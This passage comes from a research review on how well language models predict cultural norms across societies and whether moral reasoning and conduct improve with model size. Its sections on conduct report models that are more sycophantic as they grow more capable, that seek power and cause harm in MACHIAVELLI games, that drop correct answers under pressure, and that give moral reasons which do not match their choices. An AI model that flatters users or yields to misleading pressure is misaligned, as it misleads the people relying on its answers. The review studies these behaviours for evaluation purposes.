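| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

The models predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as those in the survey, and they often misjudged which societies were stricter. Correcting for sampling error raised the ratio of predicted to surveyed differences only to between 0.47 and 0.54, and the correlations across societies only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

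The high correlations within societies are compatible with this, because some acts are more acceptable than others almost everywhere. A model with no information about particular societies could do well on that measure by predicting the worldwide average for each scenario in every society.

The models' advantage over individuals also shrank. GPT-5 had predicted norms more accurately than 99% of the Americans in the earlier study, but across the 90 societies it beat an average of 55% of respondents, and only 5% in the society where it did worst. Its average error was 9% of the scale's length in the first study and 17% in the second. The two studies used different scenarios and scales, so not all of this change comes from adding other societies.

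The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of the respondents in a society were students. But this is unlikely to explain most of the models' errors. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its answers with the students' ratings, the correlation across societies was 0.30, only slightly higher than the 0.28 for the general question and the full samples. The survey's results on belief in God and two other values also correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those of representative surveys.

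### Why a model might make societies look alike

A model that lacks information about how societies differ should give similar estimates for all of them, so a narrow range of estimates doesn't by itself show that training pulls every society towards one average. If a forecaster has no idea whether a society is strict about singing in a park, the safest guess is the worldwide average. Suppose that a model's estimates for a scenario have the right average and a correlation of r with the true values across societies. Their squared error is then smallest when their standard deviation is r times the true one. With a correlation of 0.3, the best ratio of standard deviations is 0.3. The models' ratios were 0.43 to 0.49, so their estimates varied too much, if anything, given how weakly they correlated with the true values in a typical scenario.

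Similarly, prompting in local languages increased the predicted differences between societies much more than it improved their accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the task for 30 scenarios in 16 societies, using the survey's own translations. For Claude Opus 4.6, using the local language instead of English doubled the size ratio from 0.41 to 0.82, but the correlation across societies rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Across the four models, the correlation rose by 0.04 to 0.12 and the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points.

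Some of the extra variation may have come from the language. To check, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's language. This added differences between the countries' results, which matched the survey better than those from English prompts in two models but not in the other two. The survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and no model recovered the differences between those two countries in either English or Arabic.

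Models may know more than these prompts brought out. Eriksson and colleagues say their study can't separate missing knowledge from poor prompting or poor use of the scale. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* that simple changes to prompts help models capture the range of people's answers to a question, including for 144 moral scenarios rated by a representative American sample. But that range reflects differences between individuals, and a model could learn to describe it without knowing which societies are stricter. In the 90-society study, asking the question more directly or using a scale from 0 to 100 left the size ratio between 0.41 and 0.55.

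### Where the errors are largest

The models predicted norms for some behaviours much better than for others. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviour that respondents considered vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences in this kind of behaviour. Travel guides, for example, warn visitors about kissing in public but rarely about reading a newspaper. The study covered only 15 behaviours, so other explanations are possible.

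This supports the view that data is what matters, if "data" means text about a particular norm in a particular society. People in a country could write a vast amount of text and hardly mention the rules they take for granted.

The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, but adjusting for two features of those societies' ratings removed most or all of this advantage. The correlations between error and the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. More developed societies had more typical norms, and their ratings varied more from one scenario to another. Both features would reduce a model's error even if it knew nothing specific about the society. The variation matters because the models exaggerated the differences between scenarios, so their estimates were further off in societies where average ratings were closer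 together.

A more direct test is whether a model can predict how a society's norms differ from the worldwide average. For each society, Eriksson and colleagues measured how far the model's estimate moved when people there found an act one point more acceptable than the worldwide average. GPT-5's estimate moved an average of 0.25 points in the West, 0.25 in Africa, 0.28 in Latin America and 0.38 in Asia. The other models' figures were also highest in Asia. These regional figures are uncertain, but they show no Western advantage, which is surprising if a society's total amount of text determines how well a model predicts its norms.

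The models did show a Western tendency when the researchers named no society. Their answers closely resembled their own estimates for the United States, which was the closest match among the 90 societies for three models and the second closest for the fourth. The answers were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings of the scenarios.

### Whether the amount of text explains the errors

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to answer a 24-question survey of cultural values as an average person from each of 20 countries. The models' accuracy for a country correlated strongly with its share of web content and with its GDP. However, the United States was far ahead of every other country on both accuracy and web content, so it may account for much of the correlation between them. The researchers also estimated a country's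 web content from the share of the web in its main language, which credits the United States with English pages written elsewhere.

The measure of fit divides a country's distance from the average of all the countries by the models' error for that country, so a model that always answered with this average would score 1. The United States scored 1.99, but 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1, including China at 0.87 and Bangladesh at 0.59. For those 15 countries, the average would have been a better guess than the models' answers. If models knew the average and fell back on it when they lacked knowledge of a country, they would score 1 there, so missing knowledge alone would not explain the lower scores. Models from Chinese companies also fitted the United States better than China.

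*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models' answers to 144 World Values Survey questions with the answers of people in 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers closest to those of countries such as the United States and Chile, and much further from those of Egypt and Myanmar. Its answers also fitted Slovakia and Mongolia surprisingly well, which the researchers take as evidence that the amount of text alone does not explain the fit. But the average of all countries' answers matched Slovakia and Mongolia even better than DeepSeek-R1 did, so the model may fit them well simply because their opinions are close to the average.

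A better test is to compare models of the same size trained on different text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, wrote questions about local culture in 11 languages. Each question has one checkable answer. On the 84 French questions, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters got 11 right, and a general multilingual model of the same size got three. The models also differed in other ways, and the questions tested facts, not judgements. *CultureScope*, a 2025 study of Spanish and Chinese culture, likewise concludes that cultural ability depends on cultural knowledge, not just language skill, and that extended reasoning does not reliably make up for missing knowledge.

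Adding the missing data also seems to help. *NormViz* (2026) reports that fine-tuning 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter image-and-text models on examples of social norms significantly improved their performance for under-represented non-Western countries, especially in the smaller model. At least some of the errors therefore come from missing examples rather than an inability to learn the norms.

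Even so, collecting more text from the same sources might not close the gap between societies. Suppose a model's error about a society is proportional to the amount of text about it raised to the power −0.1, and there is 100 times as much text about one society as about another. The error is then about 1.6 times as large (100^0.1) for the society with less text. Ten times as much text about each society would reduce both errors by 21% and leave their ratio unchanged. A developer would need 100 times as much text about only the society with less to make the errors equal.

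### Larger models and cultural differences

Making a model larger doesn't change which societies its training text describes. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) found that larger versions of Google DeepMind's Gopher model were better at predicting tweets in both African American and white American English. The two improved at about the same rate, so Gopher remained worse at African American English. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024) found that models predicted English social-media posts from some populations better than others, and that this pattern changed little between smaller and larger models in the same family.

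Models can look more capable on tests that use a single country's answers. *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used 12,383 questions based on the American school curriculum. Accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest version of UnifiedQA, an older question-answering model, to 68% for the largest version tested, and GPT-3.5 reached 89%. But about four-fifths of the questions test language skills, such as telling a fact from an opinion, so the improvement is weak evidence of better knowledge of social norms.

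Results across countries are mixed. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine the opinions of ten random people, then compared the shares in favour with survey results. Among three Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with better language skills matched local opinion more closely in all four languages. Among successive OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the models with better language skills tended to match less closely. How consistently a model answered the same question when asked again predicted its match with local opinion better than its language skills did.

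*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on recognising offensive and hateful language in Arabic, and racism and threats in Bengali. The larger model did better than the smaller one in Arabic but worse in Bengali. The paper's method for adapting a model to a culture raised the larger model's average Bengali score from 33 to 51, so the model's size did not limit it to the lower score.

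*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) suggests that larger models may understate cultural differences. Naming the country in a question raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's score but lowered GPT-5's. The two models come from different companies and were trained differently, so the comparison can't show that size caused the difference.

Scaling curves based on a worldwide average can hide such differences, as Takemoto's curve for driverless-car dilemmas might. Suppose one society rates an act 1 and another rates it −1. If a small model estimates 0.5 for both and a larger model estimates 0 for both, the error against the average falls from 0.5 to zero. But the average error for the two societies is one point with either model. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) argues that this kind of problem grows with the population a model serves, because a larger population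 contains more groups with their own standards for a good answer. A separate curve for each society would show whether larger models are learning its norms or only moving closer to the average.

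## Whether moral reasoning and conduct improve with size

A model that correctly predicts what people in a society call rude may still reason badly about a case that divides them, and may be rude itself. Researchers have begun to measure moral reasoning and conduct separately from moral verdicts. Larger models do not consistently reason or behave better, though some of the inconsistency comes from how researchers score the answers.

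### Why verdicts are not enough

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Most of the papers used tidy scenarios that highlight what matters morally, and they paid more attention to verdicts than to reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasoning should get more attention than verdicts, partly because reasonable people disagree about morality, so there is often no correct verdict to compare a model's with. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, use an analogy with maths to make the point. Nobody would call a system good at maths for perfectly predicting people's answers, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

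Tidy scenarios also make the task easier for the model, because they leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" that point to what is at stake. Kilov and colleagues gave 12 published scenarios to six models, all now superseded, and asked 590 people to compare the models' answers with those of ordinary people. Every model did as well as the people or better on every question, including which features mattered morally. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios with irrelevant details and no loaded words. On these, three of the six models did worse than people at picking out what mattered morally. The fitted scores imply that raters would prefer the human answer to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 59% of the time.

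The researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario, which made the comparison harder for the models. The raters didn't prefer professional philosophers' answers to those of ordinary people. Training in ethics may not help with such cases, or the raters may have failed to recognise better reasoning. If they did fail, their ratings are no more reliable than verdicts as a guide to the quality of moral reasoning.

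### Expert criteria for 1,000 dilemmas

*MOREBENCH* (2025) relies on 53 experts with a doctorate or similar experience in moral philosophy to define good reasoning. They wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal, and the user asks whether to force it down. In another, an AI system that tutors chess players must decide whether to give them less help. One criterion for this dilemma is to recognise that students who stop thinking for themselves will play worse in tournaments.

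Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria. The experts gave each one a weight from 1 to 3, or from −1 to −3 if it describes a mistake to avoid. A second expert then reviewed the list. Scoring takes three steps:

1. The model writes a reasoning trace, the text it produces while working through the problem, and then a final response.
2. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether the trace meets each criterion.
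3. The score is the weight of the criteria the trace satisfies, as a percentage of the total weight. A trace satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the mistake.

Suppose a dilemma has criteria weighted 3, 2, 1 and −2, where the negative weight marks a mistake. A trace that meets the criteria worth 3 and 1 gets 4 points, plus 2 for avoiding the mistake. It scores 6 out of 8, or 75%.

The researchers tested 14 reasoning models on 500 of the dilemmas. On average, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about logic, such as weighing one consideration against another. These averages come from the paper's results table and match the individual models' scores. The paper's text gives lower figures, 77.5% and 41.5%.

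A high score does not mean that a model reasons better than a philosopher. Experts wrote careful arguments of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, and these averaged only 53 to 55% by the same formula. The models' final responses averaged 72.3% but were much longer. The criteria reward an answer for covering many points, which a good short argument may not do.

### Testing the claim that scaling fails

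*MOREBENCH* concludes that scaling laws fail to predict moral reasoning, because the largest model did not have the best reasoning traces in any of the five families whose models clearly differ in size. The table lists the models in each family from largest to smallest. The last column comes from 150 further tests, in which the researchers told the model to reason according to a particular moral theory, such as utilitarianism.

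| Family | Reasoning traces | Final responses | Final responses, theory given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (full, mini, nano) | 61.3, 64.0, 60.9 | 73.2, 75.6, 72.3 | 79.1, 78.2, 72.1 |
| Claude 4 (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4) | 50.9, 57.1 | 65.5, 63.4 | 64.8, 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite) | 36.1, 41.4, 36.6 | 74.3, 75.0, 71.7 | 73.4, 74.1, 71.9 |
| GPT-oss (120B, 20B) | 50.8, 57.7 | 69.9, 71.7 | 76.7, 74.7 |
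| Qwen3 (235B, 30B) | 69.8, 70.3 | 77.6, 75.4 | 78.0, 75.7 |

The traces are a poor basis for comparing model sizes because a longer trace has more chances to meet a criterion, and the smaller models mostly wrote longer ones. The researchers suggest that large models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. To correct for length, they divided each score by the average length of the model's traces in thousands of characters. The largest model then scored highest in four of the five families, all except Gemini.

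This correction penalizes length too heavily. A model that writes twice as much as another needs twice the score to match it, which is impossible if the other model scores above 50%. In all five families, including Gemini, the model with the shortest traces ranked first after the correction. So neither the original ranking, which favors smaller models, nor the corrected one, which favors larger models, shows whether reasoning improves with size.

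Users of closed models usually see a summary of the trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its traces and 74.3 on its final responses, so the summaries probably leave out much of its reasoning. The final responses are a fairer basis for comparison, since every model writes them in full. On these, the largest model scored highest in two families and beat the smallest in four. (The paper's appendix says that the smallest models led in the Claude and Qwen3 families on final responses too, but its scores show the opposite.) When the researchers named a theory, the largest model scored highest in four families, on scores not corrected for length.

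Most of these gaps are only a few points, but the true gaps could be larger because of errors by the judging model. If it misjudged a quarter of the criteria at random, a true gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to 5. The results show that size made little difference among the leading models of 2025, but not that moral reasoning gets worse with size.

*MOREBENCH* also reports that trace scores had almost no correlation with scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning, or with popularity among chatbot users. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216 for traces and from −0.115 to 0.429 for final responses. With only 14 models, however, a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true one from about −0.36 to 0.67. All 14 were also strong models, and correlations tend to shrink when a sample leaves out weak ones. The correlation of 82.2% between ETHICS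 and general ability came from a much more varied group of models.

### A benchmark on which larger models did better

In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) tested a varied group of 18 open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether the models could serve as artificial moral assistants, which help people think through moral problems. They left out models that reason at length before answering.

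The benchmark tests two skills. The first is deriving a rule for a particular situation from an abstract value. For example, if a terminally ill patient asks a doctor for help to die, the value of sanctity might lead to the rule that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life. The second is applying the rule, which here means working out whether helping the patient would break it. Models had to judge examples of both kinds of reasoning that the researchers had generated with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models also had to write their own examples, which were graded by a small language model trained on human judgements. This grader agreed with people on 75% of test examples.

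Model size and family together explained 83% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.833), which ranged from 25 to 62. Scores rose by 4.74 points for each unit of the logarithm of model size. If the logarithm is natural, as seems likely from the scores, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 11 points. Llama models scored about 14 points lower than Gemma models of the same size, a larger difference than the one associated with a tenfold increase in size.

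The trend did not hold consistently among the larger models. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model beat the 27-billion one (61.9 to 59.7), Qwen's 32-billion model beat the 72-billion one (62.2 to 58.7), and Phi's 7-billion model beat the 14-billion one (49.8 to 44.9). Llama's 70-billion model led its 8-billion model by only half a point. Galatolo and colleagues suggest this is because companies train their smaller models on high-quality text written by the largest. Together with the results for the leading models of 2025, these scores suggest that size helps a great deal among small models and much less among large ones, although the two benchmarks measure different things.

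The benefit of size also depended on the skill. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, accuracy rose from 62% to 95% at writing reasoning that applies a rule, but only from 41% to 64% at deriving a rule. If both error floors are zero, the model-size exponents are 0.40 for applying rules and 0.10 for deriving them. A floor of 30% for deriving rules would raise its exponent to 0.32, but the human annotators agreed about equally well on both skills, which makes such a large difference in floors less likely. Both skills are parts of moral reasoning, so a single exponent for moral reasoning would hide the difference between them.

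### Low scores caused by the format

A model may also score badly because it answers in a form the grader does not expect. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on arguments from three articles in a philosophy encyclopedia. The models had to supply the conclusion when given the premises, or the premises when given the conclusion. Their answers were scored with F1, which falls when a model adds wrong statements or misses right ones.

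All the models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Price, which usually rises with size, made little difference to the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.51 at about three cents a question, and GPT-oss-120b scored 0.50 at about a fiftieth of that price.

The researchers read one model's reasoning and found that it understood the task but listed too many answers. A model that gives the right conclusion and three wrong ones finds everything it should, but only a quarter of its answers are right, so its F1 is 0.4. In a second round, the researchers told five newer models how many premises the argument had. Claude Opus 4.5's score for finding premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.49 to 0.67.

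With the best format for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. These scores overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the best format after seeing the results. Using a single improved format for every model raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58 and left GPT-5.1 about 0.09 ahead of the others. So the format explains a good part, but not all, of the low scores and the differences between models.

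The test may measure memory as much as reasoning. Removing the encyclopedia passage often raised the scores for finding conclusions and otherwise barely lowered them, presumably because the models already knew these famous arguments. The test also had no human scores for comparison, and its automated grader agreed only moderately with a human grader.

### Conduct in older models

Ren and colleagues' comparison of chat models from 2024 and earlier included two tests of conduct. MACHIAVELLI puts a model in text adventure games and records how much it seeks power and harms others. The other test measures sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers. Ren and colleagues scored both so that higher numbers meant better conduct, then calculated each test's capabilities correlation, which compares how models rank on the test with how they rank on general ability.

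The correlation with capability was −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI and −66.8% for sycophancy, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. With 26 models, the 95% confidence intervals are about −74% to −14% for MACHIAVELLI and −84% to −38% for sycophancy. MACHIAVELLI scores also varied little between models, so any decline there was small. Since ETHICS scores rose with capability in the same study, models could evidently get better at recognising what is wrong without behaving better.

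Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with general ability and scores on tests of conduct do not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without checking each new test. Their caution is sensible because they had only one test of knowledge and two of conduct.

### Pressure to change a moral answer

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models give way to social pressure. They asked nine models factual questions and moral questions from ETHICS, each with two options. They then repeated the questions with a note that favored one option without giving reasons, such as a claim that leading experts had declared it "the only correct answer". The favored option was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

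On factual questions, models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when the note was right and abandoned 32% of their right answers when it was misleading. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. More capable models were better at resisting misleading notes on factual questions, but on moral questions resistance had almost no correlation with ability. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad and that scaling alone is unlikely to fix this.

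The moral half of the experiment has a serious flaw. Before any pressure, the models got only 50.3% of the moral questions right, which is about chance. Llama-3.1-70B got 49.4%, although it had correctly classified about 94% of the justice and duty items in ETHICS in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues. Something about the two-option version probably made the scores understate the models' ability.

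This undermines the main result. Each note contradicts the model's first answer, so it is helpful when that answer was wrong and misleading when it was right. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, only luck separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and it should abandon both equally often. The two 37% figures would then match even if the model handled social pressure well.

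The experiment does show how easily a model drops an answer when someone contradicts it. The table gives the share of answers marked correct that models abandoned after a misleading note. The last column gives the results when models wrote one or two sentences of reasoning before answering.

| Model | Factual | Moral | Moral, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 68% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3B | 42% | 68% | 75% |
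| Llama 8B | 47% | 38% | 57% |
| Llama 70B | 8% | 10% | 31% |
| Qwen3 14B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 36% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 68% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 13% | 34% |

When the models answered directly, the larger one in each family kept its moral answers more often, except for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. This smallest model is one reason there was no overall trend. It may have chosen the same option regardless of what the note said, since it changed its answer 91% of the time when it had to write out its reasoning.

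Reasoning made most of the models give in to the note more often. In a sample of cases where a model gave in on a moral question, the note had usually influenced its reasoning. One model argued that staying up late to help a boss was acceptable because people commonly accept it. On factual questions, models more often reached the right answer in their reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

### Knowing a norm and following it

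Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, including the words of honest people and swindlers. To predict both well, the model has to learn what honesty requires, but the training objective doesn't reward honesty over deceit. How the model behaves as a chatbot depends heavily on later training, which usually rewards responses that people like.

Suppose raters reward 60% of answers that agree with them and 40% of answers that don't. A small model that can't infer a rater's beliefs will agree half the time and be rewarded 50% of the time. A larger model that can infer them will be rewarded 60% of the time by always agreeing. The larger model behaves worse because it is better at inferring what people believe, even though it may correctly classify flattery as dishonest.

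Rewards are not the whole explanation, however. Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation for sycophancy (−65.6%) in models that had not yet had chatbot training. Perhaps a better text predictor is better at detecting what the user believes and producing text that agrees with it.

Instructions can change a model's conduct even when its size stays the same. When Kim and Flanigan told models not to conform to other people's opinions unless the evidence supported them, the share of correct moral answers that models abandoned fell from 37% to 16%. The models also became less willing to correct wrong answers, as we would expect if the labels had little connection with what the models knew.

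A model's stated reasons can also differ from its choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate over 600 answers from 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to following universal principles (stage 6). About 86% of the answers were in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of people. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but even the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 5.17 out of 6, which left little room for improvement.

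Some models gave high-stage moral reasons but chose an action that better fitted a lower stage. The gap was widest in medium-sized models such as GPT-OSS-120B and narrowest in the largest models with extra training in reasoning. The two groups differed in both size and training, so we can't tell which narrowed the gap. Kasat and colleagues suspect that chatbot training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the substance. The results fit that suspicion, but the scale classifies the kind of reason a model gives and can't show whether the reasoning is good.

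Reasoning affects the choice in at least some models. When *MOREBENCH* replaced GPT-oss-120b's own reasoning with an expert's argument for the opposite action, the model changed its choice about 81% of the time, compared with 2% when the argument supported its original choice. A model's conduct could therefore improve with better reasoning or worsen with a persuasive bad argument.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

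The uneven progress in moral reasoning may come from the difficulty of checking answers more than from morality itself. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven progress in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. The model makes many attempts, and the successful ones shape its later behaviour. Developers find this method harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. To grade answers to a moral dilemma, an expert has to write more than 20 criteria, and the model that applies them makes mistakes.

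If this explanation is right, models should also struggle with open-ended tasks that have nothing to do with morality. Newsroom America reports that the evaluation organisation METR published results for some such tasks in November 2026. Models continued to improve quickly at tasks such as coding, but when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. Designing such tests is hardly a moral task, so morality can't explain that failure. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

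The preference models described earlier provide something closer to a scaling curve. WorldPM's largest version kept improving on questions with correct answers but not at predicting chatbot users' choices. The Skywork models also improved more slowly at predicting users' choices, unless disagreement between users limited how accurate those predictions could be. Few of those choices were about morality. The table sorts the evidence by both distinctions.

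| | Agreed or checkable answers | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | ETHICS scores rise with general ability | Size makes little difference to reasoning about dilemmas among leading models |
| Non-moral | Rapid progress in mathematics and coding | No useful AI-designed tests; slower or stalled progress in predicting users' choices |

The two rows look alike, which favours checkability over morality as the explanation. The two moral skills that Galatolo and colleagues tested fit the same pattern. Models improved quickly at judging whether an action breaks a stated rule, which is fairly easy to check, and slowly at judging what loyalty or sanctity requires in a new situation, which is much harder to check.

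Some evidence does not fit this explanation. Ren and colleagues found that older models' scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended conversations, had a correlation of 78.7% with general ability, almost as high as for ETHICS. Performance on open-ended tasks can therefore improve with general ability, at least among weaker models. More capable models were also more sycophantic, even though a program can easily check whether a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. A checkable kind of conduct therefore does not improve unless developers train for it.

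A direct test would apply the same scoring method to moral and non-moral problems. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, scores answers against lists of criteria, and *MOREBENCH* notes that longer answers tend to do better on it too. Researchers could run the same families of models on medical questions and moral dilemmas, limit all answers to the same length, and choose problems on which experts disagree equally often. If larger models pulled ahead on the medical questions but not on the dilemmas, how easily answers can be checked would no longer be enough to explain the difference.
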